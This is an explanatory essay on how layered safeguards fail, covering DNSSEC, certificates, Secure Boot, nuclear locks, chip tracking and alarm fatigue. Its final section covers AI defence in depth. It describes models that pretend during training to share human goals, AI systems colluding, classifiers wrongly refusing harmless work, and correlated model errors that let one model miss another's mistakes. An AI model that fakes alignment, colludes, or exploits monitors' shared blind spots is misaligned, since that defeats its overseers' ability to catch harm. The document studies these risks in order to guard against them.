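Ordinary DNS answers carry no proof of who sent them, so someone between a user and Slack's servers could send the user to a false address. *DNSSEC* adds signatures, which *resolvers* (the servers that look up names for users) can check. The operator of .com publishes a fingerprint of Slack's key, called a DS record. A resolver that finds this fingerprint rejects any answer for slack.com that lacks a valid signature. If there is no fingerprint, it accepts unsigned answers.

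Slack wanted DNSSEC partly because an American government security standard requires it. Two attempts to turn it on in September 2021 failed. Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* describes the third, on September 30:

1. Engineers signed the records, tested them with many public resolvers and waited three hours. Then they published the fingerprint, and all the tests still passed.
2. Some users could not connect. Slack had a *wildcard* record, a single entry that covers many names, including app.slack.com. Computers may ask for a newer type of address (IPv6) as well as the older type (IPv4), and Slack had only the older type. Amazon's Route 53, which answered for slack.com, should have sent a signed statement that only the newer type was missing. Because of a bug, the statement left out the older type too, and some resolvers, including Google's, concluded that app.slack.com had no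 address at all.
3. The engineers did not yet know about the bug. They withdrew the fingerprint, saw no improvement for nearly an hour, and then removed the signatures as well.
4. This made the outage much worse. Resolvers can keep a copy of the fingerprint for up to 24 hours, although the engineers had understood from experts that they did not keep one. Those resolvers still required signatures, found none, and rejected every name under slack.com.
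5. Signing the records again would not have helped, because Route 53 would have used a different key. Slack asked internet providers to delete their copies of the fingerprint and waited for the rest to expire.

The outage lasted 24 hours and affected less than 1% of Slack's online users, or almost 100,000 people according to a podcast page on Blubrry (2021). In step 4, the resolvers rejected Slack's unsigned answers, as DNSSEC requires. A forger's answers would also be unsigned, so a resolver that accepted Slack's would have accepted forged ones too.

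In a mailing list message titled *Slack Engineering Blog : The Case of the Recursive Resolvers*, Donnerhacke (2022) blames incompetence at both Slack and Amazon. Both companies did make mistakes. Slack had tested DNSSEC on all its other domains, but none had a wildcard record. Even so, DNSSEC made the consequences of some of these mistakes much worse. Slack's second attempt to enable DNSSEC failed because one type of record broke a DNS rule that some resolvers enforced only after signing began.

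A signing mistake higher in the DNS hierarchy affects many more names. On May 5, 2026, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, had a signing problem. Cloudflare's *When DNSSEC goes wrong* explains that operators can tell a resolver to treat a domain as unsigned in such an emergency. In its status log, copied in Pingoru's *Cloudflare incident* (2026), Cloudflare first mentioned the problem at 9:17 pm UTC and reported at 10:37 pm that it had turned off validation so that .de names would work. Until Cloudflare turned validation back on, its resolver could not have detected a forged .de address.

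### How often DNSSEC fails and what it prevents

Thomassen (2026) reports in *Rates of HTTPS misconfiguration vs DNSSEC misconfiguration* that about 1 to 2% of domains that use DNSSEC are misconfigured. He also tested a list of a million popular websites and found a similar rate for HTTPS. He cautions that the comparison doesn't measure impact, since one mistake at a domain like .de can affect every name under it.

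Ashiq, Hureau and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding DNSSEC Errors at Scale*, used 1.1 million records from a diagnostic service to study DNSSEC failures between 2020 and 2024. More than 70% had one of three causes: faulty proofs that a name does not exist, broken links between a domain and the one above it, and missing or expired signatures. Eighteen percent of the domains with such failures remained broken.

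*Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (Lian, Rescorla and colleagues, 2013) provides the most useful measurement for weighing DNSSEC's harms against its benefits. It used an advertising network to test over 500,000 users' devices. For every ten devices that gained protection when a domain adopted DNSSEC, about one lost access to the domain. If losing access for a year harms a person as much as one successful forgery, DNSSEC is worthwhile only when more than one in ten of the protected people would otherwise have encountered a forgery that year. If a forgery does 100 times as much harm, as it might on a bank's website, the threshold falls to one in 1,000. Resolvers have changed since 2013, so today's ratio could be quite different.

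None of these figures includes the forgeries that DNSSEC stopped, which are hard to count because a resolver rejects a forgery and a misconfigured domain in the same way. If 1% of signed domains are broken and one lookup in 100,000 is forged, about 1,000 of every 1,001 rejections would be mistakes. This assumes people look up broken domains as often as others, which probably overstates the problem, because popular sites tend to be better maintained. HTTPS prevents some of the harm from forged addresses, since an attacker who diverts a visitor usually still needs a valid certificate for the site.

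DNSSEC can stop a forgery only if the domain is signed and the resolver checks signatures. CircleID cites 2025 figures showing that 7% of domains were signed and the rate of signature checking was 36%. The low share of signed domains limits both the forgeries DNSSEC prevents and the outages it causes.

### Expired certificates

A *certificate* is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person, company or device, and it has an expiry date. Expiry limits how long a stolen key remains useful, but the system will fail on that date unless someone replaces the certificate first. Identical devices often share the same certificate, so one expiry can stop them all, including the spares.

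In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software disrupted mobile service for customers of several operators, including O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan. In May 2019, a certificate used in signing Firefox add-ons expired, and the browser disabled working add-ons, including security tools that block malicious scripts. In March 2025, an expired certificate made older Chromecasts, which play video from a phone on a television, fail the check that they were genuine.

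In all three cases, the products had been working and no attacker was involved. A check that ignored expiry dates would have prevented these outages, but it would also have accepted a stolen key indefinitely.

### Secure Boot in 2026

Secure Boot checks that the software that starts a PC has a trusted signature. It relies on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, the first of which was due to expire on June 24, 2026, according to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026). Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the new certificates still starts, works, and receives ordinary Windows updates, but it cannot receive new protections for the startup process, so it becomes less secure as attackers find new weaknesses.

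Replacing the certificates caused more immediate trouble. On many PCs, BitLocker encrypts the disk, and a security chip releases the key only if measurements of the startup software match the expected values. Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026) reports that HP firmware updates from early April changed these measurements, so the chip withheld the key. Users could get in by typing a recovery key, but the certificate update did not finish, and they had to type the key again at the next restart. Some other HP machines froze before Windows started.

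Three weeks after the first expiry, the problem was still not fully solved. In Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026), an administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops says that installing the new certificates triggered BitLocker recovery in tests, even with the latest firmware. Going back to the previous firmware fixed the problem on one model. Microsoft had by then paused the certificate update on PCs with known problems, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026).

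Pausing the update reduced the risk of lockouts but left those PCs without new startup protections. Some older PCs may never get them. Kundu reports in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* that Dell is not supplying the new certificates for models whose service life ended before 2026. These reports don't include the number of PCs locked out, so they can't show whether replacing the certificates prevented more harm than it caused.

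### Hardware that erases its keys

The security chip in an HP laptop withholds the key but does not destroy it, so a user who is locked out can get back in with a recovery key. Some hardware instead erases its keys when it detects tampering. Banks use such hardware to protect the keys behind card payments, and many payment terminals work in a similar way. The erasure has to be fast and irreversible, because otherwise a thief could interrupt it or recover the keys afterwards.

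Sensors may detect an opened case, a cut wire or an unusual temperature or voltage, and a battery often keeps them running when the power is off. A flat battery, a hard knock or a cold delivery van can trigger the same response as an attack. Manufacturers warn about these causes, but operators rarely publish how often their devices erase keys by mistake, so the following calculation uses invented figures.

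Suppose a company has 10,000 devices, and each mistakenly erases its keys once every 1,000 years on average. The company will see about ten false erasures a year. If thieves attack two devices a year and the tamper sensors stop 90% of attacks, the sensors prevent an average of 1.8 thefts a year. That is about 5.6 false erasures for every theft prevented, so the sensors are worthwhile only if a stolen key costs the company more than about 5.6 times as much as a false erasure.

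| | Keys backed up | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one false erasure | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly cost of false erasures | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Yearly savings, if a stolen key costs $1 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |

With a backup, the sensors would pay for themselves even if thieves attacked only one device in the fleet every 40 years. Without one, they would cost the company far more than they save. However, thieves could also steal the keys from the backup. If the backup is in an identical module in the same room, an air conditioning failure might erase both copies.

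### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have to meet two requirements, often called "always" and "never". A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise, even in an accident, after a theft or when a crew acts on its own. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code.

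Every lock that has to open is one more part that can stop an authorised launch. Suppose each lock has a 1% chance of staying shut for an authorised user and a 1% chance of opening for anyone else, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Authorised use fails | Unauthorised use succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 1% | 1% |
| Two locks, both must open | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two locks, either is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% |
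| Three locks, any two must open | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two locks, a designer can require both to open, which makes unauthorized access less likely, or accept either one, which makes locking out legitimate users less likely. Requiring any two of three locks to open reduces both risks, but only if the locks fail independently and the mechanism that counts them works. One stolen list of codes could open all three, and one bomb on the headquarters that holds the codes could leave all three shut.

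The same tradeoff applies to the codes. Giving them to more commanders makes it more likely that someone can issue a valid order after an attack, but also makes theft or misuse more likely. Some locks disable the weapon after several wrong codes, which stops a thief from guessing but can also lock out an authorised crew that makes mistakes under pressure. A better lock, such as one with more reliable parts, can reduce both risks. But once engineers have done what they can, changing who can open the lock, or how easily, tends to reduce one risk and increase the other.

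### Location checks in AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted.

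One proposed remedy is to check where chips are. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed proof of its identity. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 km away. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen could not appear to be next to a server in Malaysia unless the smuggler had copied its secret key. A slow connection can make a legitimate chip seem farther away than it is, but repeating the test and using the fastest answer reduces this problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

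#### The US proposals

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose chairman backs the act, described it as requiring location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that this version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and let existing security practices count instead.

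By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet become law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. That description does not include remote shutdown. In November the administration had not endorsed the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

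#### Nvidia's objection and the reply

Nvidia has argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a hidden access route or "kill switch" in its chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland.

Supporters reply that a location check does not need a new way into the chip. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that modern AI chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, and the method has worked in a demonstration with Nvidia's H100. The check measures how long the chip takes to respond, which does not give anyone the power to switch it off.

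Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects measurements without controlling the chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and it already covers more than 100,000 of them. The number of chips covered is not evidence that the software catches smugglers, who could simply not run it. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations in audits.

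Both sides have interests at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad with few restrictions, and it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026. It announced the new requirement the day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress about export violations. The act's sponsors want tougher policies on China and can take credit for them. Grunewald's institute works on AI policy. The Alliance for Secure AI is an advocacy group, and its head told Marketplace that at least two of the chip measures had up to a 65% chance of passing (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

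Nvidia's security objection is much stronger against remote shutdown than against location reports. When a chip only reports its location, a false alarm leads to an inquiry or an inspection, although the reports could still reveal sensitive information about a customer's data centre. But an expired certificate or a broken verification server could shut down thousands of legitimate chips at once if a failed check disables the chip. Anyone who stole the shutdown key could do the same on purpose. Delaying shutdown by several days would give operators time to correct a mistake, but it would also give smugglers more time to use the chips.

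## False alarms and how people respond to added safeguards

Chemical plants have sensors that stop the plant when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers judge these sensors by how likely they are to do nothing when the danger is real, called the probability of *failure on demand*, and by how often they stop the plant when there is no danger, called the rate of false trips.

### One sensor, two or three

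*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives simplified formulas for both. Suppose each sensor develops hidden faults at a rate of λ = 0.02 a year, any of which would stop it from tripping, and engineers test for them every T = 1 year. Each sensor also trips falsely at a rate of s = 0.1 a year, and a repair takes r = 0.01 years, or just under four days.

| Sensors needed to trip | Failure on demand | False trips per year |
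|---|---|---|
| The only one | λT/2 = 0.01 | s = 0.1 |
| Either of two | (λT)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2s = 0.2 |
| Any two of three | (λT)² = 0.0004 | 6s²r = 0.0006 |

A hidden fault lasts half the test interval T on average, so a sensor that develops such faults at rate λ has an average probability of failure on demand of about λT/2. If either of two sensors can trip the system, it fails to respond to a danger only when both have hidden faults, but it has twice as many sources of false trips. Two-of-three voting fails when any two sensors have hidden faults, and three sensors form three pairs, so its probability of failure on demand is three times that of the two-sensor system. Voting produces a false trip when one of the three sensors trips falsely (at rate 3s) and one of the other two does the same before the first is repaired (with probability of about 2sr).

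In this example, voting reduces false trips from one every five years to one every 1,700 years. If 5% of failures have a shared cause (a beta factor of 0.05), voting gives one false trip every 180 years. The probability of failure on demand rises to 0.00062 for either of two and 0.00086 for two of three. Voting then misses slightly more dangers but still trips falsely about 36 times less often. PTQ (2024), a refining magazine, warns against using simplified formulas like the ones behind these figures for real designs.

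The voting logic and the equipment it controls can also fail. In Ye's example, three pressure sensors feed one logic unit, which closes two valves, either of which can stop the flow. If the logic unit trips falsely once every 100 years and each valve closes by mistake once every 20 years, the plant stops unnecessarily about once every nine years, almost always because of a valve.

Unneeded shutdowns reduce production and can also cause accidents, because people make mistakes when they restart a plant. Suppose a real emergency occurs every ten years, and one restart in 1,000 after a false trip leads to an accident. With the shared causes included, missed emergencies and false trips from the sensors would cause an accident about once every 900 years with one sensor, every 3,800 years with either of two, and every 11,000 years with two of three. The either-of-two arrangement misses the fewest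 emergencies, but two of three is safer because it causes fewer false trips.

Ye also warns that operators who stop trusting a system may bypass it. If they bypass the either-of-two arrangement for four days a year, its probability of failure on demand rises to about 0.012, which is worse than that of a single sensor that nobody bypasses. The main international standard for these systems requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips but doesn't give a formula, and Ye says designers often ignore the requirement.

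### When nearly every alarm is false

A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an event occurs in one case out of 10,000, and a monitor is right in 99% of the cases where the event occurs and 99% of the cases where it doesn't. In a million cases there are 100 events, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the other 999,900 cases, which is 9,999 false alarms. About 99% of its alarms are therefore false.

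Requiring two such monitors to agree would reduce the false alarms to about 100 and still catch 98 of the 100 events, so about half of the alarms would be genuine. This works only if the monitors make unrelated mistakes.

Hospital monitors also produce many false alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Monitors for 461 patients produced about 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

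The hospital had caused some of this noise by adding sounds to several alarms that the manufacturer had set up as silent messages, including those for fast and slow heart rates. The monitors also missed heartbeats when the signal from one electrode lead was weak, even if another lead showed them clearly.

Other studies report very different shares of false alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one in which 15.3% of alarms were false and another in which 16.9% were properly triggered. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap, because an alarm can be correct and still need no action. In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children in Philadelphia. Almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, but only 50, or one in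 235, needed a response.

### Alarm fatigue

*Alarm fatigue* means people respond less to alarms because they hear so many. In 2010 a patient at a well-known American hospital died after repeated alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004, but there is no matching count of the lives that alarms saved.

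Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that little data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals. They filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that nurses responded more slowly to a patient's alarm when that patient had set off more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. Fatigue could explain this, but so could a heavier workload, since sicker patients set off more alarms and need more care.

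In the 2017 study, half of all alarms went unanswered for at least 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded to the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay. Nurses seem to have been good at judging which alarms could wait, although a few of the 50 responses could have been dangerously slow despite the average.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most serious alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less serious ones. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour. The study estimated that another 120 an hour would be associated with a delay of about one second for the most serious alarms and 25 seconds for the less serious ones. It did not measure whether staff dealt with the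 patient properly after confirming an alarm.

In interviews, almost all staff said that the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said that when the nurse is away, the assistant nurse and the physician may both ignore the beeping because each thinks it is someone else's problem.

### How extra people and barriers can backfire

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned against this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), citing three dangers: shared causes of failure, diffusion of responsibility, and greater risk-taking. The design researcher Donald Norman endorsed the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) and added a fourth danger, that workers defeat safeguards to get their jobs done.

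Every new guard might be working for the attackers. If each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being an infiltrator, a force of 10 has a 1% chance of containing one or more, and a force of 50 has a 4.9% chance. Bunn (2004) argues in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force can also cope better with an infiltrator. One infiltrator among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 guards probably is not. A larger force also has enough people to require that nobody is ever alone where one person could cause a catastrophe.

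People may make less effort if they expect others to do the job, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. In 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq. The second pilot was supposed to confirm what the helicopters were, but couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) explains that each pilot assumed the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

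Norman cites the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice. For that to be true, each reviewer in the larger group must have made far less effort. If one reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors, two independent reviewers do worse only if each catches less than 55%, and 100 do worse only if each catches less than 2%. It seems at least as likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot. If the drawings didn't make the correct position of the switches obvious, 100 careful reviewers could all have missed the mistake.

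In experiments, people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The effect may be weaker at work, because guards and reviewers have an assigned job and bystanders don't. Sagan illustrated how it could affect a guard force with a model in which a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and each extra guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered each guard's chance by 15% or 5% of its current value. If one successful guard is enough to stop the attack, the chances of stopping it are as follows.

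| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

The best number of guards is two in Sagan's version, five in the middle version and more than ten in the last. Bunn says no public data show which version is closest to the truth. Individual guards might even become more effective in a larger force. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if there were more of them. Bunn suggests measuring how performance changes with the number of guards in the mock attacks these sites already stage.

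Added safeguards may lead people to take more risks. Norman says that drivers with seat belts drive faster and that operators with a backup limit detector are willing to go past the first limit, but gives no figures for either. If a backup catches 90% of the times people go past the first limit, they would have to go past it ten times as often to cancel the backup's benefit.

A better-documented case is the 1986 decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that managers were overconfident partly because the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had backups. Managers believed the Shuttle would survive even if a primary seal failed. But when the primary seal failed, it led the backup to fail too, so the accident also involved a shared cause.

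People defeat safeguards when they prop open locked doors with waste baskets or write down passwords that are too hard to remember. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers do this, because finishing the work on time is a certain benefit and an attack is only a remote possibility. Ye warns that operators bypass a system after too many false trips, and their reason is similar. This seems to me the most practical of the four dangers to address, because a manager can find a propped-open door or a bypassed sensor by inspection, while loss of effort is hard to see.

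*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low, but their capacity to supervise guards stays the same. Infiltrators become more common, security falls, and managers hire even more guards until the money runs out. Diffusion of responsibility wastes effort and worsens infiltration. Risk-taking does not backfire by itself, but it leaves the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it isn't evidence that real guard forces behave this way, because Ghaffarzadegan chose the strength of each effect.

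### Organisations with good safety records

Some organisations use many overlapping checks and rarely have serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied several of them, including two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and firefighting teams, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. They attributed the good records partly to extensive redundancy, agreement that safety matters, a culture of reliability, and learning from accidents and near misses. Karl Weick and colleagues later added preoccupation with failure to this list, which should make people less likely to assume that someone else has checked.

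Dulac and colleagues dispute how much this proves. Roberts counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. An organisation with 50,000 safe operations and 50 disasters would therefore qualify. Dulac and colleagues prefer to compare accident rates over a common period, and say that carrier landings have a higher rate than many other dangerous activities.

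They also argue that the organisations faced easier problems than those Perrow had in mind. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences. La Porte himself wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. At NASA, by contrast, the Shuttle had over 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups, and more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

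These objections weaken the claim that any organisation could match the carriers' record by copying them. But the carriers and air traffic control are still evidence that layers of human checking don't inevitably lead to shirking and carelessness. It is less clear how much the layers contributed to these organisations' good records, because the researchers picked organisations that already had such records, and badly run organisations may have just as many layers.

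Perrow's theory does not fit the accident record well. Leveson and colleagues note that it puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, although no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. It rates oil refineries and mines as less accident-prone, but they have often been dangerous. The near misses that Sagan collected could mean that the nuclear forces were lucky or that their defences worked. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan concludes that the military controlled these weapons less successfully than people thought at the time, but more successfully than anyone should have expected.

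## Layered safeguards around AI models

A language model can produce dangerous instructions, and a model with access to tools can take harmful actions. Nobody can yet prove that a model won't do these things, so AI companies also use *defence in depth*, which means several protective layers arranged so that harm requires all of them to fail. Each of the usual layers can cause failures of its own.

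| Layer | What it does | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | the model may refuse harmless ones too |
| Input and output classifiers | separate programs, often smaller AI models, that block suspicious requests or answers | they can block legitimate work, slow down answers or stop the service |
| Logging and review | keeps records so that people or software can look for misuse | stored conversations can leak, and the logging can overload the service |
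| Isolated test environments | let developers test dangerous abilities away from real systems | if the isolation fails, the test itself can do harm |

### What classifiers cost

Wrongful refusals add up across safeguards and across repeated calls to a model. As an invented example, suppose that an input classifier and an output classifier each block 0.5% of harmless requests. If they block different ones, about 1% of harmless requests fail. Someone asking a single question will rarely notice, but an AI agent may call a model 50 times to finish one task. If the errors are random, about 39% of such tasks will have at least one refusal (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), even when every request is harmless. In practice, the refusals would probably cluster in subjects that resemble dangerous ones, so a vaccine researcher might be refused far more often than a novelist.

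Classifiers also take time and computing power. A classifier that needs a tenth as much computing power as the main model adds a tenth to the computing power used for every request, harmful or not. If an output classifier has to read the whole answer before the user sees any of it, the user may wait ten seconds for the first words instead of half a second. Checking the text as it appears shortens the wait, but the user may read part of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it.

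If a model and three safeguards each work 99.9% of the time, and the service stops whenever any of them fails, the service will be down for about 35 hours a year, compared with nine for the model alone. Safeguards that fail open, letting requests through when they break, would avoid the extra 26 hours of downtime but leave the service less protected during those hours. A monitoring layer that blocks nothing can also cause an outage, as OpenAI's telemetry service did in 2024.

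### Ten safeguards that may fail together

The case for accepting such drawbacks is that several mediocre layers can together provide very good protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail at once is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, ten times that of the single safeguard.

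Even a small overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the benefit of adding safeguards. Under the beta-factor model, if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures come from causes that disable all ten, the risk that they all fail together is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. That is a hundred million times the risk with independent safeguards, and no lower than the risk with the single good safeguard.

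To see how much overlap to expect, Dung and Mai examined seven *alignment techniques*, which are ways of training or designing a model so that it does not cause harm. They asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique:

- The technique costs so much that developers don't use it.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
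- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table gives their ratings, with cost separate from the other six conditions.

| Technique | How it works | Cost a problem? | Other conditions that could defeat it |
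|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | people rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | no | 5 |
| AI feedback | a model rates the answers using written rules | no | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | no | 6 |
| Debate | two models argue, and a person picks the winner | unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | developers alter patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | no | 2 |
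| Scientist AI | the model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | yes | 0, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the result | yes | 1 |

Dung and Mai sort these alignment techniques into three groups. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap but share almost all their weaknesses, because they build on the same training process. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses but cost more than private companies are likely to pay. Debate and representation engineering fall in between, and Dung and Mai think that combining the two, if they are compatible, would address almost all the failure conditions.

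They conclude that relying only on the cheap techniques is very risky. They want publicly funded projects to pursue Scientist AI, and leading AI companies to study whether debate works in practice and can be combined with representation engineering. They also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses may deserve more research than a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

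According to the ratings, every condition that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two techniques in the cheap group, so adding them to human feedback closes none of its gaps. The only weakness that debate and representation engineering share is dangerous behaviour in new situations.

However, these ratings are the judgements of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call them exploratory. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table they mark it as not prone. Nobody can turn the ratings into a probability, because two techniques exposed to the same condition need not fail on the same occasion. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which they consider promising partly because these work so differently from the techniques they rated.

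### How often different models make the same mistakes

Many classifiers and automated reviewers are language models themselves, so defence in depth depends partly on whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

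Models sometimes choose the same wrong answer because the question makes it tempting. Such answers attract people too, so agreement alone doesn't prove that the models learned the mistake from the same data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one option looked attractive.

Accurate models also agree more simply because they are usually right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which is 82% agreement by chance. One way to correct for this is

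similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5, on a scale where zero means no more overlap than chance and one means complete overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. They did not establish what caused the rise, and they used only multiple-choice tests.

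Newer models show the same pattern on a different task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation averaged 0.20 for five smaller models, which were right 66% of the time on average.

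In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the answers to 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. People's errors seem to be less alike. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although the people and models answered different questions.

### When one model checks another

Suppose that two models each make a mistake in 8% of cases, and one checks the other. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would miss 8% of the first model's mistakes. If they erred together 7.7 times as often as unrelated models would, it would miss about 62%. It would still catch about 38%, but a designer who assumed the errors were unrelated would expect it to catch 92%.

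Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard estimate of how many independent votes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

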